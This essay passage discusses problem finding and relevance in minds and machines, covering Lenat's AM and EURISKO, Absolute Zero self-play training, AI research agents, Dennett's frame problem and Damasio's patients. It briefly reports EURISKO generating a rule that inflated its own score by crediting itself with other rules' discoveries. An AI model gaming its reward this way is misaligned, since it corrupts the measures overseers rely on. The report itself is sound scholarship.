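The study also cannot show that problem finding made the drawings original or the careers successful. A student who cared more about art might have spent longer on the objects that afternoon and later put up with more years of poor pay. Someone defending the argument about preferences might even welcome this explanation, because it makes caring the cause of both. The measures of success, such as gallery shows and dealers, also came from the same art world as the raters. If that world happened to like surprising compositions in the 1960s,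 students who produced them would have done well with both raters and dealers.

A further difficulty is that moving objects around a table may already be part of solving the problem. Someone who shifts the prism to the left of the grapes is working on the composition, like a painter who paints over a corner. Later studies of similar tasks have treated the whole session as problem solving. Fayena Tawil, in *A Problem Solving Approach to Understanding Thought Processes in a Creative Task*, asked 23 art students and 23 non-artists to think aloud while they drew from an array of 30 objects, and described what they did as solving a complex, ill-defined problem. Boldt and Kaufman (2023) had 266 undergraduates think aloud during a drawing task. They wrote that researchers had mostly studied how people generate ideas and still understood the other parts of creative work poorly.

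Getzels distinguished three kinds of problem, as the opening chapter of Davidson and Sternberg explains. A presented problem is given to the solver. A discovered problem already exists, but nobody has pointed it out to the solver. A created problem does not exist until someone invents it. The drawing task mixes these kinds. The psychologists asked the students to make a drawing, and each student created the problem of making a particular one. The students decided by their own taste when an arrangement was worth drawing, and the raters decided what counted as original. The psychologists did not investigate where the students' taste came from.

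### AM, a program that looked for interesting mathematics

One can look up the criterion a program uses. *AM* (Lenat, 1976) describes a program that developed new mathematical concepts, guided by about 250 heuristic rules, or rules of thumb. Douglas Lenat gave it about a hundred incomplete concepts from elementary set theory, such as sets, lists, union and equality. He did not give it numbers, a theorem to prove or any particular concept to look for.

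AM kept an agenda of tasks, such as "find examples of this concept" or "generalise that one". It calculated each task's priority from two factors, the strength of the reasons for doing it and the combined worth of the concept, the kind of action and the part of the concept concerned. The concept's worth counted for half of the second factor. AM carried out the task with the highest priority, which usually added new tasks to the agenda.

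AM's rules included tests of interest, one of which concerned conditions that are almost never true. AM generated pairs of lists, checked whether they were equal, and found that they rarely were. A rule then led AM to look for a weaker version of equality that would hold more often. The original test compared the first items of two lists and then went on to the remaining items. When AM dropped the comparison and kept only the instruction to go on, two lists passed whenever they ran out at the same time, so the new test was for having the same length. AM arrived at something that works like a natural number by replacing every item in a list with the same mark, since rows of identical marks differ only in how many marks they contain.

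AM then moved on to addition, multiplication and divisors. Another of its rules was to look at extreme cases, so it looked for numbers with very few divisors. Only 1 has exactly one divisor, and the numbers with exactly two are the primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on). AM also conjectured that every number is a product of primes in only one way, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The second claim is Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1742. AM had no means of proving anything, so it could not begin to solve the problem it had found.

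In one experiment, Lenat gave all of AM's starting concepts the same worth. The program then wandered for long stretches but made largely the same discoveries, more slowly. His choice of starting worths had therefore not determined the results by itself, but Lenat had also written the rules that raised or lowered the worth of concepts during the run.

Researchers disputed how much Lenat had built into AM. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and F. K. Hanna compared his written account with what they could establish about the program itself. They argued that the two did not match well and that some important discoveries depended on steps much more specialised than the general rules he described. In the same year Lenat and John Seely Brown offered their own explanation for AM's success. AM's concepts were short programs in the language Lisp, which is closely related to elementary mathematics. Small changes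 to such programs often produce another mathematically meaningful concept, as when a test for equality turned into a test for equal length. On this account, some of the credit for AM's success belongs to the designers of Lisp.

Both criticisms are about how AM came up with its candidates. They matter a great deal to any claim that AM was as creative as a mathematician, but they have little bearing on who supplied the criterion. Even on the most generous reading, AM looked for rare conditions and extreme cases because its author thought they were interesting. He had good reason to think so, since mathematicians have often found them fruitful. AM had no access to that reason, and it could determine whether primes were more worth studying than, say, numbers with exactly 14 divisors only by applying the rules it had.

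AM's discoveries became less frequent as it moved away from set theory, because rules that suited sets gave less guidance about numbers. Lenat therefore designed his next program, EURISKO, to change its own rules. It scored each rule's worth partly by how useful the rule's results were. One rule it produced reached almost the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. A person reading the list could see that this was useless.

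### Absolute Zero, a model that sets its own exercises

Researchers often train language models on questions with known answers, rewarding the model when it gets one right. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single model write the questions as well as answer them, without any human-written exercises.

Every exercise consists of a short program, an input and the program's output. For example, a program that doubles a number and adds one gives 7 for an input of 3. The model, acting as proposer, writes the program and the input, and a computer runs the program on that input to get the output. The same model, acting as solver, then gets an exercise with one part missing. It may have to predict the output for 3, find an input that gives 7, or write a program that fits several input-output pairs, such as 3 giving 7 and 5 giving 11. The computer can check all these answers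 by running code.

The proposer's reward depends on how hard the exercise is for the solver. The solver tries each exercise several times, and r is the share of attempts that succeed. The proposer gets nothing if r is 0 or 1, and 1 − r otherwise. The last column below shows another rule a designer could have chosen, r × (1 − r).

| Share of attempts that succeed | Reward in Absolute Zero | Reward under r × (1 − r) |
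|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The proposer gets no reward for an exercise the solver always gets right or always gets wrong, on the reasoning that the solver learns little from it. The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest exercise that the solver still gets right occasionally, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as rewarding moderate difficulty the most. If the solver makes eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.875 for one success, 0.5 for four and nothing for none. Under the alternative rule, it would earn the most for four successes. An experimenter could find out which rule produces better solvers, but only after deciding what counts as better, such as higher scores on mathematics tests.

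The method worked well by that standard. One seven-billion-parameter model, already specialised in code, improved its average score across coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 examples that people had selected, scored 48.6. The gains in mathematics are more surprising, because the model had practised only on coding exercises.

Zhao and colleagues write that the model generates its tasks and goals entirely by itself. That is true of the individual exercises. The only example they gave it was a program that returns its input, and they note that the model could have started without it. But they chose the three kinds of exercise and the reward. They also excluded programs that used certain risky software packages or gave different outputs on different runs, and they instructed the model to propose exercises unlike its earlier ones. The model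 had also already learned from a great deal of human writing, so it started with some idea of what a program might be for.

The reward is nearly Polanyi's remark about chess written as a formula. A chimpanzee never solves the chess problem and a great master always does, so the proposer would earn nothing for giving it to either. The formula doesn't include whether a solution would be worth the effort. Suppose the proposer writes one program that shuffles letters pointlessly and another that works out which ambulance can reach a patient first. If the solver gets each right a quarter of the time, the proposer earns 0.75 for each. The reward can therefore be used to select exercises that are useful for learning, but it doesn't depend on whether the skills are worth learning.

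### Is finding a problem only more solving?

One can describe everything these programs did as problem solving. On this view, finding a problem is a search like any other. AM searched among possible concepts and Absolute Zero searches among possible exercises, much as the General Problem Solver searched among positions of disks. There is also some evidence that proposing good exercises takes little special training. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model only to solve exercises, and asked it to propose them without training it to do so, its average score fell from 46.8 to 45.4.

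Psychologists have similar reasons for doubting that finding a problem and solving it are separate activities. The chapter in Davidson and Sternberg counts recognising a problem as a stage of solving it, and adds that recognising a problem is hard to separate in practice from defining and representing it. Polanyi says that a student working on a mathematical problem relies at every stage on the same ability that let the student see the problem in the first place, the ability to sense that something hidden is within reach.

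Omeonga wa Kayembe (2025), in *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI*, takes the opposite position. She describes "problem-seeking" as a bodily function that identifies needs and final goals, such as food or self-fulfilment, and thinks AI lacks it. Her evidence, the titles and other details of 157 YouTube videos about AI, has little bearing on this claim because it can show what people say about machines but not what machines can do. Absolute Zero is a counterexample if problem-seeking only means coming up with new and suitable tasks. But if it means having a need that makes some tasks matter, Absolute Zero is not evidence for or against her claim, because its designers supplied the standard.

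So the objection is probably right about the mechanism, since nothing in these cases requires a special faculty for finding problems. It is still possible to find a problem without solving it, or to solve one without finding it. AM found Goldbach's conjecture without being able to solve it, and a cat can fall out of a shed without having found a problem. But this doesn't show that finding problems takes a separate faculty, any more than the fact that people with no talent for proofs can state a hard theorem shows that stating theorems does.

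The objection does not remove the need for a prior preference, though. If finding a good problem is itself a problem, it needs a criterion too, and the regress of criteria starts again. In AM the regress stopped at Lenat's rules, and in Absolute Zero it stops at a formula that a research team wrote down. Nobody wrote down a criterion for the art students, so it is much harder to say where the regress stopped for them. A student might well have thought about why one arrangement was better than another, and this could have changed the student's taste. Someone who believes that reasoning can produce final preferences will therefore find the art students more promising than the programs, although the study offers no example of reasoning doing so.

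### Who chooses the problems in AI research

AI research is a harder test than short coding exercises because nobody has a formula for a good research question. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that the company now has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It adds that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, which Fortune (2026) noted the company was careful to stress.

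OpenAI also sorted the text its coding agents produced by phase of research, from deciding what to work on through designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the output. This is a company's account of its own work, and the amount of text is a poor measure of who decides, since a four-word instruction like "Drop the vision project" could redirect a team for a year. The figures also reflect what researchers asked the agents to do, so they don't show how well the agents would choose what to work on if allowed to.

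Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents more freedom. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for using the model and separate credits for computing. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. The researchers who wrote the original papers had worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and they graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 and the other a 1.

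The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas closely resembled those of the human authors. They abandoned these ideas after testing them on small datasets that they had picked by hand or generated. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Its early choice is hard to compare with that of the art students who started drawing at once, because an hour spent drawing a few objects is not much like a week of experiments.

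The agents gave serious and minor criticisms similar weight. Each agent could send its draft to an automated reviewer, which never recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues found that the reviews listed many of the faults that the human experts considered most damaging, such as the hand-picked examples, alongside numerous minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to change the research.

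The agents had an explicit goal, which was to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. In one sense they could not tell what mattered, but which faults would get such a paper rejected is a question of relevance to that goal. An agent better at predicting reviewers' decisions might have identified those faults without acquiring any new preference. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents failed because they lacked creativity, had poor judgement or tended to get locked into a conclusion.

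The evidence is also thin, because the test used only two papers and the graders knew that an AI system had written what they were reading. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers with newer models. Stronger agents may well do better. But even an agent that earned top marks would be answering a question that someone else had thought worth months of work.

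## Dennett's robot and the bomb: deciding what is relevant

The agents that wrote research papers had a clear goal but had trouble telling which criticisms mattered most for reaching it. Dennett's 1984 paper *Cognitive Wheels* illustrates this difficulty with a story about robots that try to save a battery from a bomb.

### Three robots and a wagon

The first robot, R1, has no task except to fend for itself. It learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. R1 finds the room and the key, sees that the battery is on a wagon, and works out that pulling the wagon out of the room will bring the battery out too. It pulls the wagon out before the bomb goes off, but the bomb is also on the wagon. R1 knew that and still did not infer that the bomb would come out with the battery.

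The designers decide that their next robot, R1D1, must deduce the side effects of its actions as well as the intended effects. R1D1 thinks of the same plan and starts deducing. It has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is proving that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels, when the bomb explodes. Everything R1D1 deduced was true, but it had no way of putting deductions about the bomb ahead of deductions about the walls.

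The designers give the last robot, R2D1, a method for labelling each implication as relevant or irrelevant. R2D1 sits outside the room and does nothing. When they shout at it, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications, and that it adds each irrelevant one it finds to a list. The bomb goes off again. R2D1's labels may all be correct, but it has to work out each implication before labelling it, so it does all of R1D1's work and the labelling as well.

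Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky on why rules about relevance do not help a system that works by logical deduction. In classical logic, a new axiom can add conclusions but never remove any. A robot given the axiom that wall colours are unimportant can still prove everything it could prove about them before, and can now also prove that these results are unimportant.

Better predictions would not be enough either. Dennett imagines that R1D1 has the right probability for every effect of its actions. It believes, for example, that the wheels will make an audible noise with probability 0.7864, that the room will contain no live elephants with probability 0.999996, and that the bomb will stay on the moving wagon with probability 0.997. It still has to find the belief about the bomb among the others in time to use it.

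### The frame problem in logic

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced the term "frame problem" in 1969 for something narrower. They wanted to describe the effects of actions in mathematical logic, and found that they also had to describe what each action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules, written here with an arrow for "results in":

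- Paint(x, c) → Colour(x) = c
- Move(x, p) → Place(x) = p

In words, an object has the colour that someone has just painted it, and is in the place to which someone has just moved it. Suppose that object A is red and in the house, and that someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. We would expect a blue object in the garden. The rules let us prove that A is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because they do not rule out that moving an object changes its colour. We need a further rule, called a frame axiom:

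- If Colour(x) = c, then Move(x, p) → Colour(x) = c

If we substitute A, blue and the garden into the axiom, we can conclude that A is blue after the move, because it was blue before. We need a similar axiom for painting, that painting an object leaves it where it is.

Two frame axioms are easy to write, but M kinds of action and N properties require nearly M × N of them. If there are 100 kinds of action and 1,000 properties, and each action changes two properties, the programmer has to write 100 × 998 = 99,800 frame axioms. She cannot replace them with a single rule that colours never change, because painting an object changes its colour.

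She needs a default rule that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Researchers call this the common sense law of inertia. The rule has an open-ended list of exceptions (someone might move the object into a pot of paint, for example). Classical logic cannot express such a rule, because in classical logic a new fact never cancels an old conclusion. Researchers therefore developed logics that allow new facts to cancel old conclusions.

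Early versions went wrong in simple cases. In the Yale shooting problem, which Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published in 1987, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires at a victim. A logic that only minimizes the number of changes allows the victim to die, but it also allows the gun to become unloaded during the wait and the victim to survive.

Raymond Reiter's 1991 solution uses one rule for each property instead of one for each pair of an action and a property. For example, an object is blue after an action if and only if the action painted it blue, or it was already blue and the action did not paint it another colour. The same rule covers moving the object, selling it and sitting on it, so 1,000 properties need about 1,000 rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the technical problem is more or less solved, and the philosopher William Seager agrees in *Frame Problems,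 Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*.

This solution does not by itself save R1. Applying the law of inertia carelessly leads to R1's mistake of concluding that the bomb stays where it was because the action moves the wagon. A programmer can add a rule that things on a wagon move with it, but then she needs exceptions for things that fall off or that someone has tied to the wall. Dennett says that nobody has a good rule for when to stop patching and look for another approach, though he does not claim that such patches must fail.

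### Knowing what to ignore

This work led philosophers to ask more generally how a system can ignore what is irrelevant without first examining it. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes the problem as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" respond to what is relevant in a given context. John Vervaeke and two colleagues, whose list Seager follows, find the same problem in areas such as conversation and sorting things into categories, and call the ability to solve it relevance realization.

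Relevance changes with the task. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the pot. If the robot is cleaning the cupboard, it matters more that the shelf where the cup stood is now bare. A programmer could list the relevant facts for each situation, but the robot would then have to recognise which situation it is in, and to do that it must know which features of the situation are relevant. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI, called this a regress of contexts. It resembles the regress of criteria, but it concerns which facts to consult rather than what to want.

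Seager quotes the philosopher Ronald de Sousa's paradox that we have to ignore most of the inferences we could draw, but seem to need to examine everything to know what we are entitled to ignore. Seager compares this to a paradox in Plato's dialogue *Meno* about how anyone can look for something they do not know, since people who already know it do not need to look and those who don't won't recognise it when they find it. Similarly, it seems that we cannot pick out the relevant facts without first checking which ones are relevant.

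One answer to Meno is that a searcher can have a test without having the answer. Someone with a bunch of unlabelled keys does not know which one opens the shed, but she can try each in the lock. This answer does not resolve de Sousa's paradox, because trying every fact is what R2D1 did. A system needs to skip facts in bulk, as someone looking for books about bombs uses the library catalogue and never opens the gardening books. She may miss a gardener's memoir with a useful chapter on digging up an unexploded shell. So a system can ignore things without examining them, as long as some mistakes are acceptable. The paradox is insoluble only if the system must be certain that everything it ignores is irrelevant.

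But someone had to organise the catalogue, and the reader had to think of looking under "bombs". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about search engines. They need only a fraction of a second to find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but the user has to supply the words. Philosophers ask how a system could work out that bananas and mandolins were relevant to its task in the first place.

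### The number of possible chess games

A system may have to ignore an enormous amount even when it has a complete list of the facts. Suppose a chess game lasts 60 turns, counting both players' turns, with about 30 legal moves at each. Then there are 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences of moves. A machine that checked a billion billion sequences a second would need about 10⁶³ years to check them all.

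Looking only six turns ahead leaves 30⁶ = 729 million sequences, and considering only three moves at each turn reduces this to 3⁶ = 729. But the player then needs a way to choose the three moves. Seager points out that a program like the General Problem Solver could treat choosing good shortcuts as another problem, but that the number of possibilities would explode again.

Alpha-beta pruning lets a chess program reject some moves without examining every reply. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level, then finds that a different move would let the opponent take its queen for nothing. It can skip the opponent's 29 other replies to that second move, because the move is already worse than the first. The method finds a move as good as the one a full search would find, and in the best case it examines 53,999 final positions instead of 729 million.

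So a system can sometimes prove that a possibility is irrelevant without examining it, though de Sousa's paradox makes this sound impossible. The proof depends on the rules of chess, which determine everything that can happen next. It also depends on a goal, since the program can stop examining replies only because it scores losing the queen as bad.

Most situations have no such rules. Dennett retells McCarthy's story about a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two people, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. Someone suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by the bridge. Told there is no bridge, he suggests a helicopter, and when he hears the official solution, he objects that the boat might leak. The puzzle's wording rules out none of this. Most people never think of a bridge, but they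 would use one at once if somebody mentioned it.

### Why logic makes no two things more alike

A robot might avoid examining everything by treating a new situation like the most similar one it has met before. R1, for instance, might have remembered pulling a cart with two boxes on it. But the robot would need a way to tell which earlier situation was most similar, and Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem, proved in the 1960s, shows that logic alone does not provide one.

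Suppose birds are either big or small and either white or dark, so there are four kinds. A predicate here is defined by which of these kinds it is true of. It can be true or false of each kind, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 predicates, including one that is true of all four kinds and one that is true of none. A predicate that is true of two given kinds can be true or false of each of the other two, so any two kinds share 2 × 2 = 4 predicates.

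| Pair of birds | Predicates true of both |
|---|---|
| Big white and small white | white; white or big; white or small; any bird |
| Big white and big dark | big; big or white; big or dark; any bird |
| Big white and small dark | white exactly when big; white or small; dark or big; any bird |

The big white bird and the small dark one share as many predicates as the two white birds do, even though they seem to have nothing in common. By this count, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two different swans are to each other, which is how the theorem got its name.

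One could reasonably object that "white exactly when big" is not a real similarity, but this means giving some predicates more weight than others, and the reason for doing so has to come from outside logic. A goal could supply that reason, since a buyer of white feathers does not care how big the bird is. Experience could also supply it. If white birds turn out to have the same diet, and birds that are white exactly when they are big have nothing else in common, then "white" is the more useful predicate for predicting what birds eat. The theorem therefore does not show that values must come before categories, just as the no-free-lunch theorem did not show that a search must start from a goal.

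A system can also learn weights that work well but differ from ours. Seager describes a 2016 experiment by Pedro Tabacof and Eduardo Valle, who used an image classifier that correctly labelled pictures of a volcano, foxes, bananas, an ambulance and an abaya. After they changed the pictures so slightly that people could hardly tell, it labelled all five as the same kind of mushroom. The classifier was relying on details that people ignore.

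### Fodor's fridge and Hayes's reply

The philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked the common sense law of inertia, which holds that most actions leave most things unchanged. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on. Switching on the fridge then changes a property of every particle in the universe, so the law is no longer obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that logicians can easily write a rule for this effect, but Fodor asked what entitles them to leave "fridgeon" off the list of properties.

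Hayes replied in 1987 that philosophers had missed the point. AI researchers wanted a notation for what a system knows about change, not an account of what it ought to know. He told Fodor that "we are trying to do cognitive science" and asked whether Fodor was. In effect, he was saying that philosophers were using the name for a different problem. In *Frame Problem* (1998), Lormand likewise finds only a superficial connection between the original problem and philosophers' objections to computer models of the mind. Dennett more or less concedes this, apologising for taking over the term and borrowing Hayes's name for the broader problem, "the whole pudding".

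Hayes was right that these are different problems, so the logicians did not necessarily fail just because the general one is still open. Hayes also said that there are plenty of practical reasons for preferring ordinary predicates to strange ones. But as Seager points out, those reasons are available to a programmer who already has the right categories and only needs to give them to a machine. A robot that has to cope with unfamiliar situations cannot always count on a programmer having done this.

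### How hard it is to find the relevant features

Kwisthout (2012), in *Relevancy in Problem Solving*, asks how much computation it takes to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. He imagines standing outside King's Cross station in London and wanting to get to Trafalgar Square. The amount of radiation from the Pleiades is irrelevant to this problem, but the time matters, because at 3 a.m. he would probably need a taxi.

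In Kwisthout's formal version, a situation has many features, and a test determines whether it counts as a solution. The task is to find the smallest set of features that always gives the same test result as the full set. He proved that this is NP-hard, even if every feature has only two values, such as old or young. Roughly, this means that a method that solved every case quickly would also give fast methods for a huge range of other problems that computer scientists believe have none.

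To see how the proof works, suppose a lamp lights exactly when a switch is on and 50 other yes-or-no settings satisfy some complicated rule. If at least one combination of settings satisfies the rule, the switch is relevant, because with that combination it determines whether the lamp lights. If no combination does, the lamp never lights and the switch is irrelevant. So anyone who could quickly decide whether the switch is relevant, whatever the rule, could also quickly decide whether any such rule can be satisfied, which is an NP-hard problem. Trying every combination of the 50 settings could take 2⁵⁰ checks, or about a million billion.

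The result concerns finding the smallest set of relevant features in the hardest cases, so it does not mean that finding relevant features is usually hard. Kwisthout leaves open whether a set that is nearly the smallest would be easier to find. A robot could manage with such a set, since a few unnecessary features would only slow it down. The formal definition also covers only features that affect whether an outcome counts as a solution, not those that matter only for reaching one, such as which door is locked.

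Kwisthout suggests that people rely on a rough expectation, drawn from experience, of how likely a feature is to matter. This expectation can mislead them. One puzzle, for example, asks for three connected straight lines that pass through nine dots arranged in a three-by-three square. The puzzle can be solved only because the dots have some width, which lets slightly slanted lines cross a row of them off-centre. People who have done a lot of geometry tend to treat dots as points without any size, so they miss the solution. Kwisthout adds that working out this expectation for every possible feature would bring the frame problem back "in disguise".

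The test is the part of this set-up that matters for the argument about preferences, and Kwisthout assumes the solver already has it. A system can have a complete and exact statement of its goal and still face a very hard search for the features that matter to that goal.

### Acting before the analysis is complete

Loui (2013), in *Defeasible Decisions*, avoids the regress by letting a system act on an analysis that it might have to revise. In his example, he is choosing between renting an Alfa Romeo and renting an economy car, which is worth 2 to him. He thinks there is a 0.4 chance that his department will pay for the Alfa. The Alfa is worth 10 if the department pays and −1 if it doesn't. Its expected value is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−1) = 3.4, so he should rent it. Then he considers how the head of his department will react, which lowers the two values to 8 and −4. The expected value falls to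 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × (−4) = 0.8, so he should rent the economy car instead.

If he had needed to decide before he thought of the head of department, he would have rented the Alfa. Loui accepts this. His system never sorts all the facts into relevant and irrelevant ones. It follows a strategy to build up an analysis, and most irrelevant facts never come up. When time runs out, it acts on the best argument so far, so a robot like this would at least do something before the bomb went off.

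The strategy still has to be good, and Loui says that telling good strategies from bad ones happens beforehand, "off-line". Fodor made a similar objection to people who pointed out that humans also overlook things. We do, but this does not explain how we draw the line between what we consider and what we leave out, or why we usually draw it in a useful place. A programmer could draw the line for a machine, while in people it presumably comes from some combination of evolution and learning.

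### Emotions as a way of settling relevance

De Sousa proposed in 1987 that emotions do much to determine what we treat as relevant. Someone who hears footsteps behind her on a dark street stops thinking about dinner and starts noticing doorways, without first considering dinner and concluding that it is irrelevant. In de Sousa's account, emotions control which features of a situation stand out and which lines of thought seem worth following, so they narrow the options before reasoning starts.

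Seager develops the proposal by comparing emotions with perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal to someone who has measured them. The visual system works fast and uses only some of what the person knows. De Sousa thinks emotions temporarily work in a similar way. This makes them quick, but it also means they can direct attention to the wrong thing.

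Emotional responses can also be learned. De Sousa thinks that children learn typical situations and the normal responses to them, first from daily life and later from stories and art. Seager gives the example of a pilot who is terrified when a red light comes on in the cockpit. Nobody is born afraid of red lights, but a trained pilot does not have to work out that this one matters more than the others.

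The proposal might also explain some remarkable failures. Seager describes a worker who was filling a petrol tanker with water to drive out the flammable vapour. He could not see how high the water had risen, so he lit a cigarette lighter to look. The inference he missed was simple. If de Sousa is right, the man may have known that petrol vapour burns but felt no alarm to bring this to mind.

Something like fear of bombs could have helped R1D1 by making it consider the bomb before the colour of the walls. But the designers would have had to connect the fear to bombs in advance, and R1D1 would still have had to infer that the bomb would move with the wagon. Many everyday cases also involve little emotion. In Dennett's own example, he makes a midnight snack and takes for granted that the turkey will move with the plate when he carries it to the table. Seager suggests that when things go well,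 emotion may amount to little more than a sense of "getting on with things". That sense seems too vague to pick out the fact about the turkey from everything else Dennett knows about his kitchen.

Seager admits that it is "a big assumption" that emotions direct us to what is really relevant, and that nobody can yet explain how the brain does it. In the pilot example, the light frightens the pilot because of what the pilot has learned about it, so much of the sorting of relevant from irrelevant took place during training. A full account would have to explain how that training worked. If the proposal is right, though, people who lose normal emotional responses should have trouble deciding what to attend to, even if they can still reason. Antonio Damasio's patients with brain damage provide a partial test.

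If emotions settle relevance, they probably settle value as well, because being afraid of a bomb involves both noticing it and wanting to avoid it. De Sousa thinks emotions can detect values that are real features of the world, which he calls axiological properties. Seager thinks emotions project these properties onto the world, as some philosophers think vision projects colours onto objects, although what we project depends on what our surroundings offer us. De Sousa's view leaves more room for saying that someone like Ben, who is indifferent between a flooded bedroom and a dry one, has missed a fact.

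### What the robots already had

All three robots start with the same goal, to fend for themselves, and each infers that this means saving the battery. So the story shows that having a goal is not enough to tell what is relevant. The General Problem Solver did not face this difficulty because its programmers gave it a table linking each difference to the relevant operators. Dennett's robots had no such table, and almost anything in their world might turn out to matter.

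If they had been as indifferent as Ben, no fact about the room would have been relevant to them. Relevance therefore depends on having a goal, but also on knowing how the world works and being able to bring the right part of that knowledge to mind.

The story does not clearly support the argument about preferences, even if that argument is right. Reasoning may always depend on a prior selection of relevant facts that it did not make, but that selection does not have to come from a preference. R1 already had the preference it needed but lacked something like a habit of expecting loads to move with their wagons.

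Reasoning about goals needs the same kind of selection. A person who wonders whether comfort is worth having will think about illness, boredom and what she has given up for comfort in the past, not about how many times a wagon's wheels turn. If she could not leave out irrelevant facts, she would never reach a conclusion about comfort or anything else. So if anyone can reason their way to a new goal, a mechanism that settles what is relevant before reasoning starts might make this possible.

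## Patients who can reason but no longer act on what matters

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a man they called EVR, who still reasoned well but chose badly, much as one would expect from de Sousa's proposal about emotions. Damasio later wrote about him as Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994).

### Elliot's test scores and his decisions

Elliot had been a happily married father of two and a leader in his community, according to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* At 35 he had surgery for a brain tumour. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) write that the operation damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower, inner part of the frontal lobes, roughly behind the bridge of the nose.

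His intelligence was still superior when Eslinger and Damasio tested it, and some people thought he was faking his difficulties. But he could no longer hold down a job. Despite warnings about his business partner, he put his savings into their venture and went bankrupt. He divorced, remarried and divorced again. He also struggled with small decisions. He could spend hours choosing a restaurant, comparing menus and seating plans and driving to each place to see how busy it was, and still not decide.

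In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested whether Elliot's trouble came from no longer knowing how to deal with people or what his actions would lead to. They described social situations to him and asked him to think of responses, predict consequences and find ways of reaching a goal. He did at least as well as healthy people. But after listing plenty of reasonable options in one session, he said that "after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do".

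Damasio concluded that Elliot could not give different values to different options, which made his "decision-making landscape hopelessly flat". But Elliot checked how busy each restaurant was, so he still treated some facts as relevant to a good dinner, and presumably preferred a good dinner to a bad one. Damasio's description fits Ben better, who scores a flooded bedroom and a dry one alike and would have no reason to look at a menu.

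He may instead have lacked a sense of when to stop. Suppose the best and worst restaurants on his list differ by two points of enjoyment, and every half-hour of research takes away half a point. After two hours he has lost as much as the right choice could gain him. Damasio describes another patient with similar damage who spent most of half an hour comparing two dates for his next appointment, weighing his other engagements and the likely weather. When Damasio suggested the second date, the man agreed at once. He apparently did not mind which date he got, and most people who don't mind just pick one. They rarely get stuck in the regress of criteria, because they stop looking for a reason when the choice isn't worth the effort.

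### Somatic markers

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). *Unconscious knowledge* describes it as a scientific version of what people call gut feeling. It has four parts:

1. Something happens to a person and her body reacts. For example, she feels sick when a charming business partner loses her money.
2. Her ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and that reaction.
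3. When she meets another charming partner, the link revives the reaction. Often her brain only imitates the bodily change, which Damasio calls the "as-if body loop".
4. The feeling marks the new partnership as bad, so she can drop the idea before she has worked through all its consequences.

On this account, Elliot's damage left him able to list a partner's faults but stopped any of them from alarming him.

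The somatic marker hypothesis is about how people apply values to new situations. It does not explain why losing money feels bad, because it starts from a reaction the body already has. So even if Damasio is right, somatic markers are only part of an account of where value comes from.

### Four decks of cards

In 1994 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and two colleagues published a card game, now called the Iowa Gambling Task, meant to reproduce Elliot's kind of trouble in the laboratory. A player starts with $2,000 and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a loss. *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* gives the net results and the number of losing cards, and the other figures can be calculated from the payment on each card.

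| Deck | Payment on each card | Payments over ten cards | Losing cards in ten | Losses over ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $1,000 | 5 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | $1,000 | 1 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | $500 | 5 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | $500 | 1 | $250 | +$250 |

A player who drew all 100 cards from decks A and B would lose $2,500, while one who drew only from C and D would win the same amount. In the original studies, healthy players tried all the decks and then moved towards C and D. Patients with ventromedial damage kept returning to A and B.

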